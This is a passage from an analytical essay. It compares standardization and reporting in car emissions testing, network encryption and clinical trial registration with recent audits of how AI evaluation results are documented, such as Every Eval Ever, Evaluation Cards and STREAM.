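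Plug-in hybrids, which can run on a charged battery or on fuel, account for much of that difference. Their official figure is based on an assumption that greatly overstates how often people drive them on electricity. Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official value. For 2024, Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* puts the ratio at six. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports an average of 145 grams per kilometre on the road, against an official 24. The EU plans to correct the assumption in 2027, and carmakers want it to cancel the correction. They know the number is wrong, but a more accurate one would cost them money, which is a simpler obstacle to change than the ones in Arthur's model or Farrell and Saloner's.

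The fuel meters may do more to restrain manufacturers than a better test would. All new cars have had to carry them since 2021, and manufacturers and governments report the readings in a common form. EU law also requires the Commission to consider a mechanism that would tighten a manufacturer's targets if its gap grows. Such a rule would remove most of the value of the €10 trick in the example. It would combine a fixed method for comparing cars before sale with a shared record of results that companies can't easily prepare for.

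### One cipher for every Wi-Fi network

The first Wi-Fi standard, published in 1997, offered only one way to encrypt traffic, called WEP. WEP combined each packet with a stream of random-looking bits generated by the RC4 encryption algorithm. A sender must never use the same stream for two packets, because an eavesdropper can combine the two encrypted packets to cancel out the stream and, by knowing or guessing the contents of one, read the other.

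To vary the stream, WEP attached a 24-bit number to the network's secret key for each packet. That allows about 16.8 million different streams, which sounds like plenty. But if the sender picks the numbers at random, the chance of at least one repeat passes 50% after about

1.18 × √(2²⁴) ≈ 4,800 packets,

and a busy network can send that many in seconds. In 2001 cryptographers also showed how to recover the secret key itself from intercepted traffic.

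Networks using WEP couldn't simply switch to another cipher. Housley (2015), in *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms*, written for the Internet's main standards body, explains that the choice of algorithm had shaped many other details of the protocol, which made an already large effort harder. In 2003 the industry released a stopgap that still used RC4 so that existing equipment could run it, and in 2004 it released a version with a stronger cipher. Some companies took longer to move. From 2005, thieves stole at least 45 million payment-card numbers from the American retailer TJX, which was still converting its shops from WEP. Canadian investigators thought the thieves had probably got in through the shops' wireless networks.

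### Ciphers with numbers

RC4 also protected a large share of the world's web traffic in the Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol, but engineers could remove it from TLS without replacing everything around it. When a browser connects to a website, it sends a list of the sets of algorithms it can use, each identified by a number from a public registry, and the website picks one. Number 5 stands for a set that includes RC4, and number 47 for a set that includes AES, a newer cipher. After researchers published more practical attacks on RC4 in 2013, a website could stop accepting number 5 and use number 47. The standards body banned RC4 from TLS in 2015, and the main browsers dropped it the following year.

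The comparison with WEP isn't entirely fair, because WEP used RC4 especially carelessly, so TLS's engineers had more time than WEP's. Housley also notes that attackers usually exploit how a protocol uses an algorithm rather than the algorithm itself. In those cases a new number in the registry may not be enough, and engineers have to change the protocol.

TLS comes close to the arrangement that advocates of formats and registries want for AI. It has a common format for announcing the method, a registry of methods, and freedom to change them. But Housley recommends limiting this freedom by having every product support at least one strong algorithm in common, since otherwise two computers might have no shared way to communicate securely. Standards bodies should list these required algorithms in a separate document, so that they can update the list without reopening the whole protocol. The registry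 should never reuse or delete an algorithm's number, only mark it as outdated.

Old methods can stay in use for years after their replacements are standardized. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts 23 years between the standardization of AES in 2001 and the final withdrawal of the older cipher it replaced. In 2005, researchers found a weakness in SHA-1, an algorithm used in digital signatures, but NIST's deadline for abandoning it completely is the end of 2030. Server operators fear that removing an old algorithm will prevent some customers from connecting. After a 2011 attack on the way TLS used some modern ciphers, many websites turned those ciphers off and went back to weaker ones.

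Attackers can also exploit the choice of methods. In a *downgrade attack*, someone who controls part of the network between a browser and a website alters the browser's list of methods so that only a weak one appears, and the website accepts it. In 2015 researchers demonstrated this against deliberately weakened encryption that American export rules had required in the 1990s. About 8% of the million most popular websites that used TLS still supported it, long after the rules had ended. Engineers can defend against such attacks by having both computers check that nobody changed the list, but the check also relies on an algorithm, and the defence fails if an attacker can break it.

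TLS's designers responded by offering fewer options. Earlier versions had accumulated more than 300 registered combinations of algorithms, while version 1.3, published in 2018, started with five. These counts slightly overstate the reduction, because version 1.3 negotiates some algorithms separately. It removed many options that experts no longer trusted but kept the numbering system for adding new ones. Browsers and websites have since used a new number to add protection against future quantum computers, without waiting for a new version of TLS. By late 2025, this protection covered more than half of the human web traffic passing through Cloudflare, one of the largest web delivery companies.

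Competition alone can't select strong ciphers, because a web page looks the same to its reader whether the encryption is strong or weak. Housley thinks the choice is often better left to experts. Even a skilled administrator can struggle to configure a long list of options safely, and bugs in rarely used code can go unnoticed for years.

The history of AES is probably the best argument for eventually agreeing on one protection method. Its predecessor, DES, became an American standard in 1977 even though critics objected that its key was too short, and in 1998 a machine built for the purpose found a DES key in 56 hours. To replace DES, NIST invited proposals from anyone and received 15 serious candidates. Cryptographers spent a little over two years trying to break them before NIST chose one in October 2000. AES is still secure, and because almost everyone uses it, many people have looked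 for flaws. But NIST standardized the method only after an open contest in which failures were fairly easy to recognize, since a cryptographer who breaks a cipher can publish the attack for others to check. Two experts may disagree for years about whether a safeguard on an AI system would stop a determined attacker.

### When a number depends on its procedure

These histories suggest that a format can leave the method open when the quantity exists whether or not anyone measures it, as long as the format records the likely error. A mercury thermometer and an electronic one should agree more closely as they improve, because both measure the same temperature. The diameter of a round particle is similar, which is why NanoDefine could let laboratories choose among several techniques.

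Other quantities are partly defined by the procedure used to measure them. Engineers measure the hardness of a metal by pressing a particular tip into it with a particular force, and a different tip gives a different scale. A car has no single true fuel consumption, because consumption depends on the journey. Better instruments would not make a test in city traffic agree with one on a mountain road. If a form had a field for "grams of CO2 per kilometre" but didn't specify the journey, manufacturers could fill it in completely and honestly and readers would learn very little.

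For quantities like this, a record has to identify the procedure and its version, as people do when they give a CVSS score, and readers should compare only results that share both. Different groups can still use different procedures. TLS works well although different pairs of computers use different ciphers, because only the two computers in each pair have to agree. A common procedure is necessary when somebody has to rank everyone on one scale or enforce a limit, such as the 50% threshold for nanomaterials or the car emissions limits backed by fines. Most of INSPIRE's map data had no such limit, so common measurement rules would have mattered less there.

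Most AI test scores, like fuel consumption figures, depend on the test used. If Company A's model scores 64 on a biology test, that result applies to 100 particular questions under particular settings. There is no true biology score that a different set of questions would necessarily approach. A registry can list Company A's 64 beside Company B's 41 if both entries name their tests. But a law that forbids the release of any model scoring above 60 must specify the questions, which gives developers a reason to prepare for them. This adds to the problem that models become too capable for their benchmarks to measure.

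Secret questions and unannounced tests would make such preparation harder, much as testing cars already on the road does. But AI regulators mostly lack an equivalent of the fuel meter, which lets the EU compare a laboratory figure with readings from millions of cars within a few years of their sale. They have no comparable data on whether a model's answers would help someone build a biological weapon, and no one would want to wait for it, so a test of that ability could grow less accurate for a long time before anyone could measure the error.

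## Trials and before-and-after studies of reporting rules in medicine

In 1996 medical journals began asking researchers to follow a common checklist when they reported clinical trials. In 2005 a group of leading journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers hadn't entered in a public registry. Neither rule told researchers which treatments to test, what to measure or how many patients to recruit. Researchers later studied what the rules achieved, and a few ran experiments that randomly assigned which authors got a checklist. This evidence is better than the histories of networks and maps because nobody set up a comparison in those cases.

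Editors hoped to stop researchers from leaving disappointing trials unpublished, as they often did, and from measuring many outcomes and then emphasizing whichever looked best. By the usual statistical threshold, a heart drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on any one outcome. If researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that it appears to help on at least one is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. If researchers register their main measure (the primary outcome) before seeing any data, readers can find out whether they changed it.

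### No registration, no publication

A 1997 US law required companies to register many drug trials, and the government opened a registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its journals would also require registration as a condition of publication. According to *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, researchers who began recruiting from July 2005 had to register before enrolling their first patient, and those with older trials had until 13 September 2005. *The ICMJE and URM* describes a minimal set of registration data, which the editors later replaced with a list of 20 fields from the World Health Organization.

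In *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) compared the registry's records before and after the deadline. The number of registered studies rose from 13,153 to 22,714 in under five months, with a spike in the weeks around 13 September. Universities, foundations and similar organizations had registered 273 trials of treatments by May and 4,825 by October. Companies more than doubled their total. The 1997 law didn't cover 45% of the trials they added, compared with 4% of those they had registered by May.

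A before-and-after study can't exclude other causes, which here include public anger about undisclosed risks of the drugs Paxil and Vioxx and the new laws Congress was considering. But neither explains the rush of registrations at the journals' deadline, or why so many of the new trials took place outside the United States. Some of the rush was a backlog of older trials, so the later figures are more informative. Laine, Horton and colleagues (2007), in *Update on Trials Registration*, reported more than 40,000 registered trials by April 2007 and over 200 new ones a week, compared with an average of about 50 a week in the registry's first five years.

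Editors didn't always enforce the rule. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study in which 28% of the trials in ten leading journals were unregistered.

Many entries also contained little information. In May 2005 the drug company Merck described the treatment in vague terms, such as "investigational drug", in 91% of its entries. The same month, ICMJE (2005) warned that editors would read the fields and treat uninformative ones as inadequate. By October Merck's figure was below 1%. The field for the primary outcome improved less. The registry made it optional, and companies left it blank in 24% of the trials they added that summer. Pfizer completed it 99% of the time and Novartis 3%. Zarin and colleagues read 657 completed entries from the ten largest companies, and only 31% gave both a specific measure and a time, such as death from any cause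 at 30 days. Others listed only "tolerability".

### Fewer trials with good news

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for an effect of reporting rules on the results of 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onward.

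Researchers registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had not declared a primary outcome, they might have presented those benefits as their main results, and the share of positive trials would then have looked much as it did before 2000.

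This is suggestive, but registration coincided exactly with the later period, so the data can't separate its effect from those of other changes over time. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, making it harder for a new treatment to show an additional benefit. The institute had also become more directly involved in designing and running trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out one rival explanation, that later trials compared drugs with more effective alternatives, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. They acknowledge that their design can't show causation.

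Their list of trials gives another reason for caution. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when the registry opened, so many of those researchers probably registered after starting. They may still have declared their outcomes before seeing the results. Thirteen of the trials appeared before 2005, so the journals' rule can't account for them. Null results are also common in very large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 of 120 significantly favoured the treatment. Registration probably contributed to the fall, but nobody knows how much.

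A fall in positive results helps patients only if doctors act on the more accurate evidence. One of the later trials found that a hormone treatment for women after menopause did harm. Kaplan and Irvin cite an economic model in which that trial returned about $140 for every dollar spent. Most of that benefit came from the trial and from doctors changing their prescriptions, though registration may have made the result harder to play down.

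### Checking papers against the registry

Registration lets readers catch researchers who switch outcomes, but only if someone compares the paper with the registry entry. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals belonged to the ICMJE and endorsed CONSORT, the 1996 checklist whose items include reporting the planned outcomes and explaining any changes. For each of the 67 trials, the team compared the published paper with the plan or registry entry from before the trial began. Whenever they found an undeclared change, they sent the journal a letter for publication.

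| Journal | Trials | Planned primary outcomes reported correctly | Trials needing a letter | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| JAMA | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |

Across all five journals, authors correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying so. These figures count breaches of the checklist, and the team didn't judge whether a change altered a trial's message. Editors at one journal thought switching was acceptable if the message stayed the same. But an earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found that switching favoured statistically significant results in about half of the trials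 where researchers had examined this.

So the editors who required registration for publication often didn't compare the paper with what had been registered. Registration still made the audit possible, because it left a dated record of what the researchers originally planned.

### A legal duty that nobody enforced

A 2007 US law requires sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. The government took a decade to specify exactly which trials the law covered. Sponsors who miss the deadline risk fines of more than $10,000 a day.

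DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 41% on time and 64% at all. The share reported on time had stopped rising more than a year earlier, and government-sponsored trials had the lowest share, at 31%. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could have collected over $4 billion in fines. They found no evidence that it had collected any, and the agency told them its goal was "voluntary compliance".

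Little had changed by 2026. FDA (2026) announced that it had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, again seeking voluntary compliance. Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026) reports the agency's estimate that 29.6% of eligible studies had not reported results. That is lower than the 36% DeVito and colleagues found, but the two analyses may not cover the same kinds of trial. According to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, the agency had issued only eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026) reports that the agency sent letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October.

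A legal duty to report results may still help even when it is not enforced. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* looked at trials that were almost all outside the American law. In October 2020, about 90% of the trials due to report had no results in the registry. The comparison is rough, since the British universities may have published their results elsewhere and drug companies have more staff for this work.

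*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) covers 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers registered 64% of them in advance but posted results in a registry for only 46%. That fits the idea that journals' demands influence researchers more than an unenforced law does, although posting results is also more work, and the law didn't apply to every trial.

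### Asking authors to use a checklist

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a format for published papers on trials. The 2010 version has 25 items and a diagram showing how many patients remained at each stage, and its developers updated it again in 2025. *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals* reports that CONSORT had been cited more than 12,000 times by 2015 and endorsed by over 600 journals.

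Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Papers in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, five of them by a statistically significant margin. For example, they were 81% more likely to explain adequately how researchers kept recruiters from knowing which treatment the next patient would get.

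But none of those evaluations was randomized. Journals that endorse a checklist may also have better editors or attract more careful authors, and reporting may have been improving everywhere. Three of the reviewers led the CONSORT group. The reviewers also acknowledged that "endorsement" could mean as little as a recommendation in a journal's instructions.

Randomized experiments remove most of these doubts, because chance decides who gets the checklist. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, recruited 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but didn't require authors to submit a completed checklist. While revising their papers, half the authors got a checklist tailored to their trial from a website, and the rest got only a tool for drawing the patient flow diagram. In the 197 papers analyzed, authors with the checklist reported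 51% of the most important items and the others reported 47%, with a confidence interval for the difference of −2 to 10 percentage points. This result is compatible with a modest benefit but practically excludes the 15-point gain the researchers had hoped for. They also had to discard 127 papers, mainly because the journals had sent them studies that weren't randomized trials.

A larger experiment tested ARRIVE, a similar guideline for animal research. Hair, Macleod and colleagues randomly divided 1,689 papers submitted to the journal PLOS ONE into two groups (*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, 2019). Half of the authors got an email requiring them to complete an ARRIVE checklist, giving the page where they had covered each item. Trained reviewers who didn't know which authors had received the email then assessed the 672 accepted papers.

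No paper in either group met all the requirements. The typical paper met 39.5% of the relevant ones with the checklist and 36.8% without it. Compliance clearly improved on only one of the 38 requirements. The share of papers describing how the animals were kept rose from 52% to 74%. The checklist also added three days to the typical paper's time in the editorial office.

The journal received completed checklists for about nine in ten of the papers it accepted, but that rate is not evidence that the policy worked, because nobody compared the forms with the papers. The journal also let papers proceed when their authors had ignored two requests for the checklist. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a journal calls a form mandatory without checking it, not what would have happened if editors had rejected incomplete papers.

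Some evidence suggests that reporting may improve when an intervention does more than ask authors to attach a form. Hair and colleagues cite evidence that reporting improved at ten Nature journals, compared with similar journals, after the ten made authors complete a checklist at the first revision. Hopewell and colleagues mention a randomized trial at one journal in which using guidelines during peer review improved papers. In another randomized trial, authors produced more complete reports when they wrote in a program with a text box for each CONSORT item, though the program still needed testing under ordinary conditions.

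### Why the condition worked better than the form

Researchers who didn't register a trial could lose the chance to publish it in a leading journal, which they badly wanted, and registering took little effort by comparison. Those who filled in a checklist carelessly lost nothing. Sponsors who withheld results could face an enormous fine, but they were so unlikely to have to pay it that the expected fine was close to zero.

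The registration rule was also easy to apply. An editor can see at once whether a paper has a registration number, while Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours to check the outcomes of a single trial. The ARRIVE reviewers had to answer 108 questions about each paper, and on one question pairs of reviewers agreed no more often than expected by chance. A journal that made every item binding would have to hire people to check the items and settle disagreements among the checkers. This favours a short list of binding fields over a long voluntary one. Software could easily reject blank fields, but it would probably accept an entry as vague as "tolerability".

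Timing also matters, because researchers register a trial before they recruit patients and can still improve a poorly defined outcome. An author who sees a checklist at submission has already finished the experiment. If nobody assigned the mice to groups at random, the checklist can at best get the author to report that.

AI has no close equivalent of the journals. A developer can publish a safety report on its own website whenever it likes, and STREAM, which draws on medical reporting guidelines, is voluntary. A regulator, a large customer or an insurer could refuse to deal with companies that hadn't registered their tests. Fines in AI laws might have the same effect if regulators impose them.

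Medicine also has far more cases to learn from. With thousands of trials a year, researchers can compare journals, randomize papers and notice when one company leaves a field blank. Too few companies build the most capable AI models for an experiment like the one at PLOS ONE, though with so few, outsiders could read every report. Medical outcomes also keep their meaning for longer. Death within 30 days is the same outcome it was in 1990, whereas AI tests soon go out of date, and the old scores stop being informative even if a registry preserves them.

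Medicine's reporting rules also came after broad agreement on a method. US law has required companies to show that a drug works through well-controlled studies since 1962, and the CONSORT reporting guideline, published in 1996, applies only to randomized trials. Researchers could argue about doses and outcomes while agreeing on what a good trial looked like. Medicine is therefore good evidence for adding binding registration to an established method, but much weaker evidence for starting with reporting formats when people still disagree about how to test.

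## Audits of how AI evaluation results are reported

Since 2025, AI researchers have audited published test results much as Goldacre and colleagues audited medical trials. They usually designed a reporting format first and then counted how many of its fields they could fill from existing reports. Most fields were empty, and it is often unclear whether the developer withheld the information, published it somewhere the auditors didn't look, or had nothing to report.

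### Model cards

The most widely used format for documenting AI models is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. A model card describes a model's intended uses, performance and limitations. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, uses the card as each model's front page, and the largest developers publish long versions called system cards.

*Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found that model cards usually described how the model was trained but often lacked sections on evaluation and limitations.

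The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers on 100 points of disclosure. Their average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition changed many of the questions and added new companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that developers became less open. Those changes are less likely to explain the gap within the 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Model cards had been available to all three companies for years, so the difference probably lies in what each was willing to publish.

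### One record per test run

The newer formats are more precise. In February 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a research network of more than 500 people, released the schema for Every Eval Ever. Batzner and colleagues divide each record into five blocks, which cover the source of the result, the model, the settings, the scores and, optionally, the model's answer to every question. Hugging Face hosts a flattened copy of some real records, including this one:

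| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who ran the test | Arcadia Impact |
| Relationship to the developer | Third party |
| Model | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Inference platform (the service that ran the model) | OpenRouter |
| Harness | Inspect AI, version 0.3.80 (development build) |
| Test | GAIA |
| Metric | Accuracy, from 0 to 1, higher is better |
| Score | 0.115 |
| Schema version | 0.2.2 |

A reader can see that an outsider ran the test and which software scored it, but the flattened copy has no column for the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, or for which GAIA questions the model attempted. The eleven models in this batch all scored 0, 1/26 or 3/26 (0.115), and the hardest of GAIA's three levels has 26 questions in its public set. Arcadia Impact therefore probably tested only that level, and comparing the 0.115 with a score on the whole of GAIA would be misleading.

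The few required fields identify the model, source, harness and test, explain how to read the metric, and give a score. Settings are optional. Batzner and colleagues created a field only if at least one source already reported the information, most contributors thought readers needed it, and they expected others to be able to supply it in future. Anything else can go in a section for additional details.

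Contributors rarely have to fill in records by hand, because converters translate the logs of three popular harnesses and many public leaderboards. HELM, a test suite from Stanford, stores its settings and results in several files, so its converter combines up to five of them into one record. Converters can introduce errors. When the one for another harness, lm-eval-harness, finds no numeric score for a question, it enters a zero and marks the answer wrong. The EvalEval Coalition warns readers of its own website not to read a blank as a zero, since a blank means that nobody reported a result.

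Every run gets its own identifier, and the maintainers never edit a record they have accepted. To correct one, they add a new record and link it to the old one. If a developer complains that a leaderboard used outdated software, the maintainers label the record as disputed and invite the developer to submit another record, but they don't rule on which record is right. New versions of the schema add fields without rewriting old records.

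By May 2026 the repository held about 230,000 results, which had arrived in 31 formats and covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). Some of those models are duplicates. The 25 most-tested models include an entry named "Human" and separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 610 and 604 results. Combined, the two Claude entries would narrowly overtake GPT-4 for second place.

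Batzner and colleagues then counted how often the records included various facts:

| Information | Share of records that include it, with the 31 formats weighted equally |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Web address or repository of the source | 96% |
| Identifier for the metric | 77% |
| Inference platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Limit on answer length | 23% |
| Model size | 3% |

The share of results that name the inference platform depends heavily on the weighting. It falls from 27% to under 2% if every result counts equally, because about 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and papers rarely name the platform. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* presents the 2% for platforms alongside a figure of less than 25% for temperature, but the two use different weightings. It also attributes both figures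 to model providers, although most of the records came from papers.

### Where the records exposed differences in method

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Suppose a passage has 1,000 words, which the model's software splits into 1,280 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model's total prediction error, or loss, is 2,174. Then

perplexity per token = e^(2174/1280) ≈ 5.47

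perplexity per word = e^(2174/1000) ≈ 8.79.

The passage is invented, but its two figures for the model Llama-2-7B come from Batzner and colleagues. One is from a research script and the other from a standard harness, and the model's loss is identical in both. For another model, OPT-6.7B, the two figures are 10.86 and 12.29.

Engineers use perplexity to measure how much compression damages a model. Suppose compression raises Llama's perplexity per token from 5.47 to 6. An engineer who compares the 6 with a published figure of 8.79 will wrongly conclude that compression improved the model.

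A record that names the kind of perplexity prevents this mistake, and if it also gives the word and token counts, a reader can convert one figure into the other. But models split text into tokens differently, so per-token figures still can't fairly rank Llama against OPT. To rank them fairly, people have to agree on a denominator, which is a decision about method. Perplexity is also unusually easy to convert, whereas no formula converts a multiple-choice score into a score on open-ended questions.

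Batzner and colleagues also used the format to check whether published results could be reproduced. They reran three older open models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the score for each answer with the official one. They matched questions across the two runs by a code computed from the text, which worked for 39 of the 42 model-benchmark pairs.

All three failures came from a benchmark of questions about whether two product listings describe the same item. Both sides had 1,000 questions with the same numbering, but none of the questions were the same. An update to a data-processing library had changed the row order in a table, so the same "random" selection picked different products. Anyone who matched the questions by number would have compared answers to different questions.

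On a reasoning benchmark, the official records gave the model Pythia-6.9B a score of zero. The model had produced answers, but each began with a line break, which the software treated as the end of the answer. The shared records showed the empty answers, but the researchers had to search HELM's own files to find the cause.

On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, the official and repeated scores agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. This does not by itself show a successful replication, because the test samples the models' answers at random, and a model that is nearly always wrong could produce the same rate of agreement. If each answer has a 4% chance of being right, two independent runs agree with probability 0.04² + 0.96² ≈ 92%, almost always because both are wrong.

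Tests of AI agents have more settings to record, including the program that controls the model. On one test of reproducing published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% with the program Claude Code and 42% with one called CORE-Agent. The older Opus 4.1 scored 42% with Claude Code and 51% with CORE-Agent, so a record that named only the model would be practically useless.

### Evaluation Cards and their four signals

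Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards on the Every Eval Ever records and added benchmark descriptions that software had extracted from papers and catalogues. They reviewed 52 papers and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists to decide what readers need. They then computed four "signals" for 101,955 results.

| Signal | What it checks | Finding, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
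| Reproducibility | Whether the record gives the temperature and answer limit, plus two further settings for agents | 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about a benchmark have an entry | The median benchmark has 10.7% |
| Provenance | Who reported the result, and whether anyone else did | 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark have one reporting party |
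| Comparability | Whether scores differ by more than 5% of the scale | 94 of 181 groups with results from several organizations do |

Developers' records had the largest gaps in the information needed to reproduce results. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6%. No agent test record gave the two extra settings.

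But a setting may be missing because the evaluator couldn't choose it. Of 213 results for GPT-5, 202 lack a temperature or an answer limit, and OpenAI didn't let outside users choose a temperature for that model. The EvalEval Coalition has since revised the rule, and its *How the four signals are computed* now lists eight items, several of which apply only to certain kinds of test. According to the coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, 78% of results leave out at least one. The drop from 96.5% doesn't show that reporting improved, because the coalition changed what it was counting and added results.

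The completeness figure is the weakest of the four. A median of 10.7% is three fields out of 28. The card-generating software had supplied descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, and among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with such a description scored 93% and the rest 11%. The median benchmark therefore almost certainly had no matching description in the collection, though a paper may document it thoroughly. Two of the 28 fields, for a preregistration link and for whether the benchmark is still maintained, were empty for every benchmark, and the software wasn't designed to fill in the maintenance field.

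The finding that most results have a single reporter is more solid, though it depends on how well the software matches different names for the same model. The problem also appears smaller for safety than for other subjects. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks but 0.8% on safety benchmarks. However, these are mostly benchmarks that outsiders can run. Nobody else can report results from a company's private test for dangerous knowledge unless the company gives them access, and a test the company never mentions won't appear in the collection.

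The last finding, that 94 of 181 groups diverge, covers only groups in which several organizations had scored the same metric, so it doesn't mean that half of all AI scores are in dispute. Reuel and colleagues found a divergence in 7.2%, or roughly 65, of the about 900 pairs of model and benchmark that had more than one reporting party. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. On a test with 30 questions, a difference of two answers is enough to cross it.

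Some scores may diverge because they come from different models. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organizations may have tested different sizes. Stating the model's size in each record would help to settle this, but only 3% of records include it.

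### STREAM and the reports on dangerous capabilities

Most of these records concern general ability. For tests of chemical and biological danger, the best evidence comes from STREAM, whose developers read three company reports in full. McCaslin and colleagues group its 28 criteria under six headings: the threat, how the test is built and scored, elicitation, the model's performance, comparison with humans, and interpretation of results. No test has to meet all 28, because some apply only when people grade the answers and others only when software does.

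Each criterion has a minimum, which earns half a point, and a standard for full credit. For example, a report meets the minimum for test length by giving the number of questions. If the company used only part of a longer test, the report must also give the original length and explain how the company chose the questions to get full credit. A company can keep dangerous details secret without losing credit if it shows them to an independent body and that body confirms publicly what it saw. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also advises evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test.

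*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* gives these results for the spring 2025 reports:

| Company report | Test | Applicable criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | The test it reported most fully | 11 of 23 |
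| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The tests it reported most fully | 5 of 19 |

A report combining the best practices from all three would have at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, fully described elicitation or specified what evidence would have changed its conclusion about the risk. Companies may leave some of this out for security or commercial reasons, but those reasons are a weaker justification for the last omission.

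Two of the missing details could change how someone reads the results. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, and that comparison showed modest progress. When the reviewers added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to choose one correct answer. The test's designers later published a harder version, in which a model must find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement the easier version had not shown. OpenAI disclosed that it had used single answers, but a reader would have needed results from a second method to learn how much that mattered.

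Two of the three reviewers normally scored each test independently, and then all three settled disagreements. For Gemini, only one reviewer made the first assessment. The companies could object before publication. The reviewers acknowledge that others might score some criteria differently. They gave no credit for information outside the company's report, even if the original paper on a benchmark contained it. STREAM is designed this way so that readers can find the evidence in one place. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the information was unpublished.

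Staufer, Yang and colleagues proposed Audit Cards in 2025 to document the circumstances of an evaluation more than its scores. The cards record who the auditors were, what access they had to the model and who reviewed their work. Most of the reports that Staufer and colleagues examined left out important details of this kind, including conflicts of interest. These omissions matter particularly for safety tests, because an outside evaluator with a week of filtered access may find much less than one with a month of unfiltered access.

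### Whether formats lead to more disclosure

Supporters of the formats can argue that they produce useful findings quickly. Four months after the schema's release, Reuel and colleagues compared results from 30 organizations and found disagreements that no single leaderboard would have revealed. Leshem Choshen, a senior member of the project, told IBM Research, "Once you have everything in one place, the discrepancies will come to light." The repeated HELM runs support that claim well. Jan Batzner also predicted that reporting practices shift once a community sets a new standard, but there is much less evidence for this.

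A standard reporting format may not lead people to report more. Model cards have been in wide use for years, yet most authors still don't describe their evaluations. Randomized trials in medicine found that asking authors to complete a checklist barely improved their papers, and Reuel and colleagues themselves argue that forms people must fill in by hand have not caught on widely. The blank fields in Every Eval Ever are only weak evidence of this problem, because many of the results date from before the schema existed.

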